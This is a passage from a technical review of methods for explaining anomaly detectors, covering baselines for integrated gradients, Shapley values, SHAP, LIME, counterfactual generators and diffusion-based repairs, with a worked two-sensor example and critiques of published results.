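*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) lists zeros (often for images) and the average of the training data as common baselines. Zeros are a poor choice for Deep SVDD. Its network has no bias terms, so with ordinary ReLU layers it maps an all-zero input to the zero vector, whose score is ‖c‖², the squared distance from the origin to the centre c. If that distance is large, the detector also flags the all-zero image as anomalous, and integrated gradients with this baseline explain the difference between two anomalies.

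### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the features are the players and the anomaly score is the payment. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and crediting each with the change in score that it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all the possible orders. For n features, writing ψᵢ for the share of feature i,

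ψᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. With two sensors the formula for the first one reduces to

ψ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The number of sets doubles with every added feature and exceeds two quadrillion at 51 features. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a family of methods that make the calculation feasible, usually by sampling some of the sets.

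The formula doesn't define v(S) when some features are unknown. A detector for two sensors needs two readings, so a missing one has to be filled in from a reference. One option is to use the value from a fixed baseline. For the two-sensor detector, as for any quadratic score, this gives exactly the same shares as integrated gradients from that baseline. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) prove that for general models, the two methods agree up to the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion if both average over the same distribution of baselines. So the reference often matters more than the choice between the two methods.

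Another option is to score the known sensors by their own distribution. Each sensor has mean 0 and variance 1, so sensor 1 alone scores 0² = 0, sensor 2 alone scores 2² = 4, and the pair scores 21.05. With no sensors known, the score is 0. The formula gives

ψ₁ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (21.05 − 4) = 8.53

ψ₂ = ½ (4 − 0) + ½ (21.05 − 0) = 12.53

Sensor 1's share is the average of its two earlier shares, 0 if it comes first and 17.05 if it comes after sensor 2 already reads 2.

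Another option is to fill in the missing sensor's value from many normal readings and average the resulting scores. The explanation then depends on whether those readings must be compatible with the known sensor's value. The table compares the options for the reading (0, 2).

| What stands in for "normal" | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The average reading, (0, 0) | 0 | 21.05 |
| The matching reading, (1.8, 2) | 17.05 | 0 |
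| Normal readings drawn at random | −1.00 | 20.05 |
| Normal readings that agree with the known sensor | 7.53 | 11.53 |
| Each sensor's own distribution | 8.53 | 12.53 |

Random draws ignore the correlation, so they produce pairs such as (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, 2) equally often, although the second would hardly ever occur on a healthy machine. Drawing values consistent with the known sensor's reading avoids this, but it requires a model of how the features depend on one another. For thousands of pixels, such a model is about as hard to build as the detector itself.

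LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on random points around the flagged input, typically about a thousand, fits a linear model to the results and reports its coefficients. It doesn't require a baseline. When the points are sampled close to (0, 2), the coefficients approach the gradient there, (−18.95, 21.05). LIME therefore compares the anomaly with nearby points, which are usually anomalous too.

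### The nearest normal example

Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, argue that the baseline should be a real normal example close to the anomaly. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people understand an event better when they can contrast it with one that could have happened instead, and that people judge new objects against remembered examples. Comparing the anomaly with a nearby example also shows the smallest change that would make it normal, which they consider the simplest explanation.

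The procedure first collects the training examples that the detector scores as most normal. It then clusters these and draws a few from each cluster, because a machine may have several normal states, as a heating system does in winter and summer, and a random sample could miss the rarer ones. For each anomaly, the procedure picks the nearest of the drawn examples and computes integrated gradients with it as the baseline.

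This removes an arbitrary choice, but the result still depends on how one measures "nearest". Sipple and Youssef accept either straight-line distance or city-block distance, which adds up the changes in each feature. Suppose the collection for the two-sensor detector contains (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1.8, 2). By straight-line distance, (1, 1) is nearest to the flagged reading and gives shares of (8.95, 11.05). By city-block distance, (1.8, 2) is nearest and puts all the blame on sensor 1.

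Ties are also a problem. In one of their diagrams, an anomaly is equally far from two clusters. Using a baseline from one cluster attributes the anomaly entirely to the first feature, while using one from the other attributes it entirely to the second. They consider both attributions valid. They also prove that nearby baselines give nearly the same attributions, so the exact choice within a cluster should matter little.

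They also prove that integrated gradients are "proportional", meaning that features with more influence receive more blame. This supports the method less than it seems to, because they define a feature's influence as its integrated gradient.

Sipple and Youssef tested the method on two real faults. The first was a failed temperature sensor in a ventilation device, with 12 measurements and 406 anomalous observations. The second was a partial failure of a small aircraft's fuel pump during flight, with 16 measurements and 448 anomalous observations. Technicians marked the measurements relevant to each fault, and the researchers set a target by dividing the blame equally among them. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between an explanation's shares of blame and the target.

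| Fault | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | No blame at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation device | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Aircraft fuel pump | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.3% |

Integrated gradients had significantly lower errors than SHAP and LIME on both faults. The last column is calculated from the error formula and doesn't appear in the paper. It shows the error of a blank explanation, which gives every measurement a share of zero and so misses a total of 1, spread over 12 or 16 measurements. Integrated gradients beat the blank explanation by less than one percentage point, and the other two methods did worse. Since a blank explanation is useless to a technician, this probably shows a weakness in the error measure, which doesn't check whether the right measurement ranks first.

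The comparison also can't show how much the nearby baseline helped, because Sipple and Youssef changed the method and the reference together. They did not report integrated gradients from another baseline, such as the average of the training data. Their detector was a classifier trained to tell real observations from random ones, so its score isn't a distance from a centre. The target came from technicians, so the test measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

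### A different reference for every set of features

Takeishi and Kawahara object to using one baseline throughout a Shapley calculation. The right value for a missing sensor depends on what the known sensors read: if sensor 2 is known to be at 2, a normal sensor 1 would be at 1.8, and if nothing is known it would be at 0. They therefore let the missing features take whatever nearby values make the input look most normal:

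v(S) = min s(y), over inputs y near x that agree with x on the features in S

On the two-sensor detector, the lowest possible score is 0 when nothing is known or when only sensor 1 is known. With sensor 2 fixed at 2, the lowest score is 4, at (1.8, 2). These values match those from each sensor's own distribution, so the shares are again (8.53, 12.53), as long as "near" is wide enough to include the readings involved. The advantage is that nobody has to model the distribution of normal data, because the search uses the detector's own score.

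A separate search for every set of features would take too long, so they use a shortcut. They run one search with nothing fixed and one for each feature fixed by itself, then average the results to fill in the larger sets. They also replace the hard limit on "near" with a penalty on the change in each missing feature, relative to its original value:

(γ / number of missing features) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² / xᵢ²

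where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The division by xᵢ² brings back a problem from relevance propagation, because a feature close to zero becomes almost impossible to move. If sensor 1 reads 0.001, the search can't raise it to 1.8 without a huge penalty, and the shares go back to roughly (0, 21.05). (At exactly 0 the formula is undefined.) So the practical version can miss the stuck sensor that the exact version would partly blame.

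Takeishi and Kawahara tested their method on six public datasets with four kinds of anomaly score. They took normal examples, altered one feature, and checked how highly each explanation method ranked that feature. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the altered feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With a density detector on the Musk dataset, their method reached 0.95, against 0.32 for integrated gradients with the training average as the reference. With the same kind of detector on network intrusion data, their method reached only 0.56, while scoring each feature by its own distribution reached 0.87.

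The same experiment includes a cleaner test, in which only the reference changed. Kernel SHAP, the standard sampling version of SHAP, ran once with eight cluster centres of the training data as references and once with the flagged input's eight nearest normal neighbours. On the five datasets with real-valued features, the neighbours did better with every kind of score, often by a wide margin. On Musk with the density detector, for example, the rank measure rose from 0.25 to 0.84. On the sixth dataset, which has yes-or-no features, the neighbours never did better, and with the density detector the measure fell from 0.78 to 0.09.

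This supports Sipple and Youssef's preference for nearby examples, but the test favours such examples. An artificial anomaly with one altered feature is otherwise a normal example, so its nearest neighbours are likely to resemble the original. Real anomalies may differ in many features at once and have no such original. When Takeishi and Kawahara tested real anomalies, using neighbours no longer had a clear lead, and no method was consistently best. However, they didn't know which features were at fault, so they substituted the feature that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups. That feature may not be the one at fault in a particular anomaly.

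### Explanations that ignore the deviation

Idé and Abe raise a more basic objection to the standard methods. They consider regression models, which predict a number from other measurements. For example, a model might predict a building's hourly energy use from the weather and the time of day, and an anomaly is then an hour when the actual use is far from the prediction. They prove that LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all "deviation-agnostic", meaning that they give the same explanation however far the observed value is from the prediction, even when used to explain the deviation itself.

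Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME give the same attributions for the deviation F(x, y) = f(x) − y as for f(x). Subtracting y leaves the gradients unchanged (∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ), so integrated gradients are the same for both. In the Shapley formula, y appears in both v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S), so it cancels out. In LIME, y changes only the constant term of the linear model, not the coefficients.

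Suppose a model of the two sensors predicts sensor 1 as 0.9 times sensor 2. When sensor 2 reads 2, the prediction is 1.8, and integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give sensor 2 a share of 1.8. That share is the same whether sensor 1 reads 1.8, as it should, or reads 0 or −5. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, had already made this criticism of LIME, which they say "amounts to assuming that the model is always right".

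Idé and Abe's alternative, likelihood compensation, searches for a small change in the inputs that would make the prediction fit the observed value. If sensor 1 reads 0, lowering sensor 2 by 2 makes the prediction fit. If sensor 1 reads 1.8, no change is needed. In one of their tests, two points had the same inputs but opposite deviations, +1 and −1. Likelihood compensation gave them shares with opposite signs, while all the other methods gave both points the same explanation.

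However, the theorem does not carry over to one-class detectors. It requires the observed value to be subtracted from the model's output, whereas a one-class score already measures a deviation. The gradient of Deep SVDD's score contains the factor φ(x) − c, so it changes when φ(x) lies further from the centre c. On the two-sensor detector, with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give (0, 4) for the normal reading (1.8, 2) and (0, 21.05) for the flagged reading (0, 2), so the explanation responds to the deviation. Even for regression, the theorem would not apply to an explanation of the squared deviation, because the gradient of the squared deviation depends on y.

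One-class explanations leave out the threshold, as the Grad-CAM maps did. Integrated gradients and Shapley values explain why an input's score is higher than the baseline's, but not why it passed the threshold.

Idé and Abe found that integrated gradients from two different baselines gave clearly different shares on the artificial test. They also trained a model to predict Boston house prices and explained one outlier with Shapley values, using ten different samples of 100 training records as references. Across these samples, the standard deviation of the share given to the number of rooms was larger than the share itself. A user who ran the method only once could not notice this, so it seems sensible to repeat any explanation with several samples of normal data.

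The standard methods still identified the most important variables reasonably well. Idé and Abe compared them with likelihood compensation on the top five outliers from each of three datasets. On average, the top quarter of the variables overlapped by 60% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the method. The signs agreed less often, for 48% to 86% of the variables. Likelihood compensation isn't a ground truth, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

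### When Shapley values blame the healthy sensor

Correlation between features is what made the two-sensor reading hard to explain. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, study what it does to Shapley values when the task is to find the faulty sensor. They score each set of sensors by how improbable its readings are in normal operation:

v(S) = −ln p(x_S)

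where p(x_S) is the probability density of those readings on their own. This is the marginal scoring used above, apart from constants and a factor of one half. For each sensor they compared two tests. One declares the sensor faulty if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold, and the other uses only v(i), the score of that sensor's own reading.

If the sensors are statistically independent, the two tests give the same result. The probability of independent readings is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each sensor. Adding sensor i to any set changes the score by the same amount, v(i), so the average over all sets is also v(i). The Shapley value gives no extra information here, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of sensors. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a screw are far from independent, and so are the sensors on one machine.

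Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added a constant error to sensor 2 only. As the error grew, the probability that the Shapley test also flagged the healthy sensor 1 as faulty approached one. The single-sensor test had a much lower false-alarm rate, which stayed constant because the test does not use data from sensor 2.

The two-sensor detector shows why this happens. If sensor 1 reads 0 and sensor 2 reads m, sensor 1's Shapley value is 2.13m², which exceeds any fixed threshold once m is large enough. However, sensor 1's share of the total doesn't depend on m. For a correlation of ρ, the share is ρ²/2, which is 40.5% here and can never exceed half. An engineer who inspects the sensor with the largest share would still choose sensor 2. The false alarms come from applying a fixed threshold to each sensor separately, so they are a stronger argument against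 automatic fault-finding than against showing the shares to a person.

But the single-sensor test ignores the disagreement between the sensors, which the Shapley value includes. With any reasonable threshold, the test would therefore not flag anything in the reading (0, 2).

A June 2026 follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, shows how much this can help. Fang and Blum (2026) replace v(S) with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the readings are with and without a fault. In their correlated examples, only sensor 1 can be faulty, and its Shapley value is then the average of two scores, one based on sensor 1 alone and one that makes the best use of both sensors. They again prove that the Shapley test and the single-sensor test are identical for independent sensors but differ for correlated ones.

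They also wrongly conclude that, for strongly correlated sensors, the Shapley test is better when the correlation is positive and worse when it is negative. Reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings turns a positive correlation into a negative one without losing any information or changing the Shapley test's error rate. In the proof, they treat a coefficient as positive, but it is negative when the correlation is negative.

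The paper's own formula for the Shapley value gives a simpler result, in which the Shapley test does much better than the single-sensor test whether the correlation is positive or negative. With a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8, a standard deviation of 2 and a fault that adds 3 to sensor 1, the single-sensor test is wrong 22.7% of the time, the Shapley test 11.9% and the best possible test 10.6%. Using the score for both sensors directly would therefore be better still. The paper reports 3.05% for the Shapley test in the positive case, which is lower than any test could achieve.

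A one-class detector can't use this result, because a likelihood ratio requires knowing what faults look like. The 2025 analysis is closer to the one-class case because it uses only the distribution of normal data. In the 2026 setting, sensor 2 is also known to be healthy, so it is a trustworthy reference for sensor 1, but in one-class detection no sensor is guaranteed to be healthy.

### SHAP on a worn gear

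In *Explainable Anomaly Detection with Neural Networks for Gear Condition Monitoring*, Herwig, Borghesani and colleagues (2025) applied these methods with Deep SVDD to existing vibration recordings of a pair of gears whose teeth wore down over 3.25 million cycles. They converted each recording into the strengths of 51 harmonics, which are vibrations at whole multiples of the shaft's rotation rate. The smaller gear has 19 teeth, which meet those of the other gear 19 times per turn, so wear should show up mainly in the 19th harmonic and its multiples.

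They trained a small Deep SVDD network on the first 58 recordings, made before the gears had worn much, and tested it on the remaining 334. The network maps each recording to a point in a plane. As the gears wore down, the points moved steadily away from the centre, and the detector missed only the earliest stage of wear.

Herwig and colleagues then used SHAP to find which harmonics mattered. For the healthy recordings, importance was spread fairly evenly, with the 19th and 38th harmonics somewhat ahead. For the worn gears, the 19th harmonic dominated. The researchers call this "particularly reassuring" because it matches what engineers know about wear.

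The result makes it plausible that the network responds to wear rather than to some unrelated change during the test. It is weaker evidence about the anomaly score, because the attributions are sums of absolute SHAP values for the network's two output coordinates. The score is the output's distance from the centre, which can stay the same when a coordinate changes. If a harmonic moves the output from one unit left of the centre to one unit right, its attribution is two units, but the score is unchanged. Applying SHAP to the distance itself would have avoided this.

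The paper also doesn't state which recordings served as the reference for SHAP. If they were recordings of healthy gears, the shares describe how worn gears differ from healthy ones. If they came from the whole test, the shares describe how each recording differs from an average that is already partly worn. Readers need this information to interpret the chart, given how much the reference mattered for just two sensors.

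Herwig and colleagues checked the explanation against the average strengths of the harmonics, and the 19th also differed most between the healthy and worn recordings. This agreement is consistent with a faithful explanation, but an engineer could have found the same harmonic by comparing the two averages, without a network or SHAP. They didn't test whether the score falls when the 19th harmonic is returned to its healthy level. Their SHAP values are also averages over hundreds of recordings from a single pair of gears, so they don't explain why the detector flagged any particular recording.

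## What do counterfactual examples show that heatmaps cannot?

A counterfactual example shows what a normal version of the input would look like. An attribution shows only which pixels or sensors matter to the anomaly score, so the reader has to work out the normal version.

Counterfactual examples help most with anomalies that have no particular location. In the coloured-digit test of Liznerski and colleagues, red digits and 1s of any colour were normal. Heatmaps marked the bar of a 7, the loop of a 9 and all of an 8, which are the parts that distinguish these digits from a 1, but did not show that the colour was also wrong. The counterfactual method produced two images for each anomaly, one with the digit changed to a 1 and the other with its colour changed to red.

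A heatmap has only one brightness value per pixel, and a green seven's colour and shape involve the same pixels. If the heatmap highlights the whole seven, its colour, its shape or both could be anomalous. Showing the contributions of each pixel's red, green and blue values separately would help, but heatmaps usually add them together.

The comparison is a little unfair to heatmaps, though, because they came from a different detector that produces its own maps. If that detector ignored colour, a map that leaves out colour is faithful to it. Computing attributions for the detector that the counterfactuals explain would have made the comparison fair.

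### How small a change is enough?

Liznerski and colleagues require a counterfactual x̄ of an anomaly x to meet two conditions:

s(x̄) ≈ 0 and ‖x̄ − x‖₁ ≤ ε

Here s is an anomaly score between 0 and 1, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, and ε limits the total change. A looser definition only requires the score to fall to the threshold.

The looser version is easy to work out for the two-sensor detector, which gives the reading (0, 2) a score of 21.05 and has a threshold of 9. If only sensor 1 changes, it must rise by about 0.83 to bring the score down to the threshold, where (x₁² − 3.6x₁ + 4)/0.19 = 9. If only sensor 2 changes, it must fall by about 0.69, where x₂²/0.19 = 9. Lowering sensor 2 alone is the smallest change when measured by the sum of absolute changes. By straight-line distance, the smallest change raises sensor 1 by 0.34 and lowers sensor 2 by 0.40. All three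 answers describe the detector correctly, but none identifies the broken sensor.

Unlike the attributions, these answers depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 4, sensor 1 would have to rise by 1.8, or sensor 2 fall by 1.13. If the threshold is below 4, no change to sensor 1 alone is enough, because the score cannot fall below 4 while sensor 2 reads 2. Counterfactuals of this kind therefore explain why an input was over the threshold.

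But the smallest change only just reaches the normal region, and a little noise could push the reading (0.83, 2) back over the threshold. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes earlier work that prevents this by requiring inputs close to the counterfactual to count as normal too. Requiring a score near zero also prevents it, but needs a larger change. In the two-sensor detector, only (0, 0) scores exactly zero, so raising sensor 1 alone would no longer work.

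### A generator with five goals

For images, one could search directly for pixel changes that lower the score. However, a deep detector may respond to a faint pattern that makes the image look no more normal to a person. Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Pro*, warn that a low-scoring image "may even resemble static noise". Liznerski and colleagues therefore train a second network, the *generator*, to make the changes. It computes

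x̄ = G(x, α, k)

from an image x, a target score α and a number k. The number selects one of two ways to change the image, which they call concepts. Training uses targets of 0, 0.5 and 1, and explaining an anomaly uses 0. The generator's training combines five losses.

The *target score* loss compares the detector's score for the altered image with the target:

−α log s(x̄) − (1 − α) log(1 − s(x̄))

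With a target of 0, the penalty is 2.30 for an image that still scores 0.9 and 0.11 for one that scores 0.1. This is the only loss that depends on how the detector scores the altered image.

The *realism* loss comes from another network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real training images. This loss is lower when the discriminator classifies the generator's images as real. The two networks are trained against each other and together form a generative adversarial network (GAN).

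The *reconstruction* loss, ‖x − G(x, s(x), k)‖₁, penalizes the generator for changing the image when the target score is the one the image already has.

The *cycle consistency* loss requires changes to be reversible. The generator receives its own altered image, with the original score as the target, and has to restore the original image. This discourages the generator from discarding the pose or background. But a red seven could originally have been green, blue or yellow, so restoring the right colour requires some trace of it in the red image. The loss therefore rewards leaving faint traces, which a detector might respond to even if people can't see them.

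For the *concept* loss, a third network takes the original and the altered image and predicts which k produced the change. Wrong predictions increase the generator's loss, so the changes for the two values of k have to be recognisably different. The training does not specify that one concept should be colour and the other shape.

The definition of a counterfactual limits its distance from the anomaly, but none of these losses directly measures that distance. A large change adds no extra loss if the generator can reverse it. For one detector, the generator sometimes changed both the colour and the digit when either change would have been enough. Liznerski and colleagues attribute this to training that converges to an imperfect solution.

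### Reading the test results

Liznerski and colleagues tested the method on three detectors: an ordinary two-class classifier and a hypersphere classifier, both trained with outlier exposure, and Deep SVDD, trained without it. To check whether each detector scores the counterfactuals as normal, they computed the AUROC for separating counterfactuals from normal test images, which should be about 50% if it does.

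To measure realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a standard image network extracts from them. They divided the distance between counterfactuals and normal images by the distance between real anomalies and normal images, so 100% means that the counterfactuals are as far from normal images as the anomalies are. They consider 50% to 100% reasonable, since a counterfactual should keep some features of the anomaly.

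The table combines these results with the AUROC for the real, unaltered anomalies, which shows how much the generator changed.

| Normal data | Detector | AUROC, real anomalies | AUROC, counterfactuals | Realism distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour, or the digit one | Two-class classifier | 97.1% | 55.6% | 56% |
| | Hypersphere classifier | 95.7% | 55.8% | 95% |
| | Deep SVDD | 76.9% | 61.5% | 83% |
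| A single digit | Two-class classifier | 97.7% | 72.0% | 43% |
| | Hypersphere classifier | 97.6% | 80.8% | 68% |
| | Deep SVDD | 78.8% | 75.2% | 100% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | Two-class classifier | 96.0% | 47.5% | 116% |
| | Hypersphere classifier | 95.9% | 49.9% | 300% |
| | Deep SVDD | 55.4% | 54.6% | 116% |
| Two CIFAR-10 classes | Two-class classifier | 93.8% | 49.0% | 103% |
| | Hypersphere classifier | 94.0% | 44.4% | 254% |
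| | Deep SVDD | 52.6% | 50.7% | 110% |

The method works best on the coloured digits. The two-class classifier separates real anomalies from normal digits almost perfectly, but hardly separates the counterfactuals from normal digits.

When a single digit is the normal class, the detector still scores many counterfactuals as anomalous. Liznerski and colleagues suggest this is because the generator has to produce two different versions, while a single digit offers few ways to be normal. When the normal digit was seven, one version tended to have a horizontal bar and the other did not, from which the researchers conclude that the detectors don't rely heavily on the bar. But these counterfactuals scored as more anomalous than real sevens about 70% of the time. The conclusion needs separate scores for each version, because the bar would matter if the versions without it scored as more anomalous.

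Deep SVDD barely detected the anomalies in the experiment on two CIFAR-10 classes, which makes its result of 50.7% on the normality test look better than it is. A generator that returned every anomaly unchanged would have scored 52.6% on that test and 100% for realism. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactuals for Deep SVDD sometimes merely reconstruct the anomaly, because the detector does not push the generator to change it.

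They also had to alter the detectors, because the generator needs scores between 0 and 1. For the hypersphere classifier, they converted the softened distance h into 1 − exp(−h), which preserves the ranking of inputs. For Deep SVDD, they changed the training objective, replacing each squared distance d² with d²/(1 + d²). For a training example at a squared distance of 9, a small change in d² then changes the loss by only a hundredth as much as before. They report that such adjustments did not affect performance, but this version of Deep SVDD averaged 78.8% on single digits, while the original reached 88.5% on its worst digit. They also trained for fewer epochs, which may account for some of the gap.

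On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier is accurate and can't distinguish the counterfactuals from normal images, yet the counterfactuals are about three times as far from normal images as the real anomalies are. With birds as the normal class, they are 4.8 times as far. The generator has evidently produced images that look unlike birds but that the detector scores as normal. That is useful to know about the detector, but it doesn't show what a normal version of the anomaly would look like. Liznerski and colleagues say the counterfactuals for the two detectors with outlier exposure are mostly as realistic as the anomalies, but this isn't true for the hypersphere classifier on CIFAR-10.

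Such images are also hard to interpret by eye. In the 2024 version of their paper, Liznerski and colleagues described the hypersphere classifier's counterfactuals for ships as normal ships. In the version published in March 2026, they report that the foreground often still resembles the original object and conclude that the detector relies mainly on the background. The CIFAR-10 figures for normality and realism are the same in both versions.

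The accuracy of the network that guesses k measures whether the two concepts are distinct, with chance at 50%. It was 99.4% for the two-class classifier on coloured digits and above 90% in most other tests. High accuracy shows that the two versions differ, but not that the difference is meaningful, because the generator was trained to make them easy to tell apart. With Deep SVDD, the network's accuracy was 97.1% on single CIFAR-10 classes, even though Deep SVDD hardly detects anomalies there.

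The last test replaced all the normal training images with counterfactuals and retrained the detectors. If counterfactuals resemble normal images, the retrained detectors should still work. With single digits as the normal class, the two-class classifier reached 91.3%, compared with 97.7% on real images. With single CIFAR-10 classes, it fell from 96.0% to 59.0%, and the hypersphere classifier fell from 95.9% to 54.8%. The original detectors had classified these CIFAR-10 counterfactuals as normal, but the retrained detectors learned almost nothing about the normal class from them.

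### A classifier that learned "blue"

Counterfactuals can also help explain why a detector misses anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues trained a two-class classifier to separate normal digits (red digits and the digit one in any colour) from blue anomalies only. This imitates a factory that has collected examples of just one kind of defect. The classifier's AUROC on anomalies of every colour was 75%, compared with 98% for the same kind of classifier trained with outlier exposure.

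The counterfactuals for a blue zero looked roughly like normal digits, but those for anomalies in colours the classifier had not seen in training, such as a yellow eight, did not. Liznerski and colleagues infer that the classifier had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly, rather than learning what normal digits have in common.

The inference is plausible, and the fall in AUROC supports it. The strange counterfactuals are weaker evidence because they may result from a flaw in the generator. The method allows the generator to be trained on the same data as the classifier, in which case its training data would have contained no yellow eights either. Even a perfect generator would leave the yellow eight unchanged if the classifier already scored it as normal. A simpler test, which needs no generator, would be to recolour the same eight in each colour and compare the classifier's scores.

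### Diffusion models

GANs work poorly on large, detailed photographs, and many recent generators are *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into an image by gradually removing the noise. They produce more convincing images, but those images also reflect more information that has nothing to do with the detector.

In a test with large photographs, Liznerski and colleagues edited each anomaly with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and then trained their own generator to adjust the result. With zebras as the normal class, horses, boars and armadillos turned into zebras with roughly the same pose and background. But the text prompt was "zebra", the name of the normal class, which steered the edit toward a zebra before the detector had any influence, so the stripes alone don't show that the detector relies on stripes.

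Averaged over zebras and the several other normal classes in the experiment, the AUROC between counterfactuals and normal photographs was 68% to 69%, depending on the detector, so the detectors still tended to score the generated images as more anomalous than the photographs. For the hypersphere classifier, one of the two concepts produced dark zebras with green and orange patterns. These received lower anomaly scores than the zebras from the other concept, so here too the detector's scores differ from a person's judgment of what is normal.

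Diffusion models can also change things that should stay the same. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) lists preserving the subject's identity as an open difficulty, and notes that text prompts alone are often too imprecise. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make a normal version of a patient's image as the baseline for an attribution. Its procedure removes clutter by suppressing small, diffuse changes from the diffusion model. But if the classifier responded to one of those changes, the cleaned-up image would omit part of the reason for the classifier's decision. Scoring the image again after the clean-up would be a useful check.

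Researchers usually can't check whether a generated image shows what the normal version would really have looked like. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) avoids this problem for brain scans by adding artificial disease to healthy scans, so the true healthy version is known. A program then outlines brain structures in the true and generated versions, and comparing the results shows whether the generator preserved the patient's anatomy. For real strokes, the difference between the scan and its generated healthy version serves as a map of the damage. The study tests the generator well, but it doesn't explain a separate detector's score.

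A more direct approach is to let the detector steer the generator. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) does this for detectors of faked images, using a flow model (a relative of diffusion models). Ji and colleagues do it for anomaly detectors.

### Repairing subtle defects

Ji and colleagues' method, AR-Pro, produces a repaired version of a defective item. It requires a detector whose score is a sum of scores for individual pixels or sensors, possibly with one extra term. AR-Pro marks pixels for repair if they score above the 90th percentile for normal training data. A diffusion model trained only on normal items fills in the marked pixels, while the method repeatedly copies the rest from the original.

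Each step makes a small correction to the image, meant to lower the total score and the score of the marked region, keep the unmarked region similar, and prevent the unmarked region's score from rising by more than a small tolerance. The repair is not guaranteed to meet these goals.

Ji and colleagues tested their method on MVTec-AD, VisA (another collection of industrial images), and sensor recordings from industrial systems. They set a threshold from normal training data at 95% confidence, and 99.26% of the repairs scored as normal. On the sensor recordings, the average was 95.33%, compared with 2.67% for the same kind of diffusion model without guidance. Because lowering the score was one of the goals of the repair, these figures show that the guidance lowers the score but don't show whether the repairs are correct.

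On one type of circuit board, the unguided model reversed the board's orientation, yet all of its repairs for that type scored as normal. An inspector who saw the reversed board would misunderstand the fault. On another type, the unguided model removed a printed label. The guided repairs kept the orientation and the label, largely because the method copies everything outside the mask.

The mask also limits the explanation, because the repair can only show a cause that lies inside it. Deep SVDD does not score individual pixels, so an attribution method would have to supply those scores first, and any error in the attribution would carry over into the mask.

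Researchers disagree about whether subtle defects need counterfactuals. Liznerski and colleagues generated good counterfactuals for MVTec-AD but found that they "do not provide valuable insight", because it is already fairly clear how a detector responds to defects. Ji and colleagues argue that an inexperienced worker may see where a circuit board is faulty without understanding why. Each view seems right for a different kind of defect. If a heatmap already marks a scratch, a picture of the unscratched surface adds little, but seeing a circuit board with the right component in place shows what is missing.

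### Time series and tables

Sensor recordings suit counterfactuals because a normal version can be drawn over the original curve. *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) gives the example of a patient's blood glucose, where the counterfactual is a similar curve that stays within a safe range. Its method generates several different counterfactuals for each anomaly, which together show where the detector's normal range ends. For the two-sensor detector, these could include both the rise of 0.83 and the fall of 0.69, so the mechanic would see both options.

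*PUPAE* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) explains anomalies in a form that engineers already use: the anomaly would be like normal data A if not for corruption B. This names the kind of fault, which a counterfactual's corrected curve alone does not. At an oil refinery, the type of corruption could determine whether to send a hydraulic engineer or an intern with a new sensor battery.

Counterfactuals for tabular data can also serve as advice. *Framing Algorithmic Recourse for Anomaly Detection* (2022) applies the idea to *recourse*, which means finding changes that would stop a record from being flagged. The changes have to be possible in practice, which rules out lowering a person's age, for example.

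A counterfactual must also be a plausible record. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) ensures this for tree-ensemble classifiers by using an anomaly detector to search for counterfactuals with a low outlier score. That check is independent of the classifier. When the model being explained is itself an anomaly detector, its own low score is not independent evidence of plausibility, so a second detector or a person has to check the record.

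Some systems for video describe anomalies in words, and users can ask them "what if" questions. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) tries this on a video of an earthquake. With the default prompt, the system described a sudden car accident, although the anomaly score stayed below 0.2 throughout. When the prompt asked which anomalies would occur without the earthquake, the system described an ordinary street scene. For a video of a storm, the system named the same anomaly even when the prompt asked what would happen without the wind. These tests changed only the prompt, so the answers don't show how the score would respond to a video without the earthquake or the wind.

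## Are detectors that explain themselves more trustworthy?

The methods described so far all add something to a finished detector, such as a set of propagation rules, a baseline or a generator. Each addition has its own errors, so a strange heatmap may come from the detector or from the explanation method. Another objection, made by Diop (2026) in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, is that SHAP and LIME run the detector thousands of times per input and still only approximate it. The alternative is a detector whose score already consists of parts a person can inspect.

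*ProtoX-AD* (2026), which introduces such a detector for time series, sets out conditions for calling a model self-explainable. The model must use its concepts to perform the task, and those concepts must be visible in the form of the input and not overlap. A further condition, called "trustworthiness", requires the model to match a comparable black box in accuracy and give similar explanations for similar inputs. But a detector could meet all these conditions while relying on the wrong evidence.

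### A score that is the sum of a map

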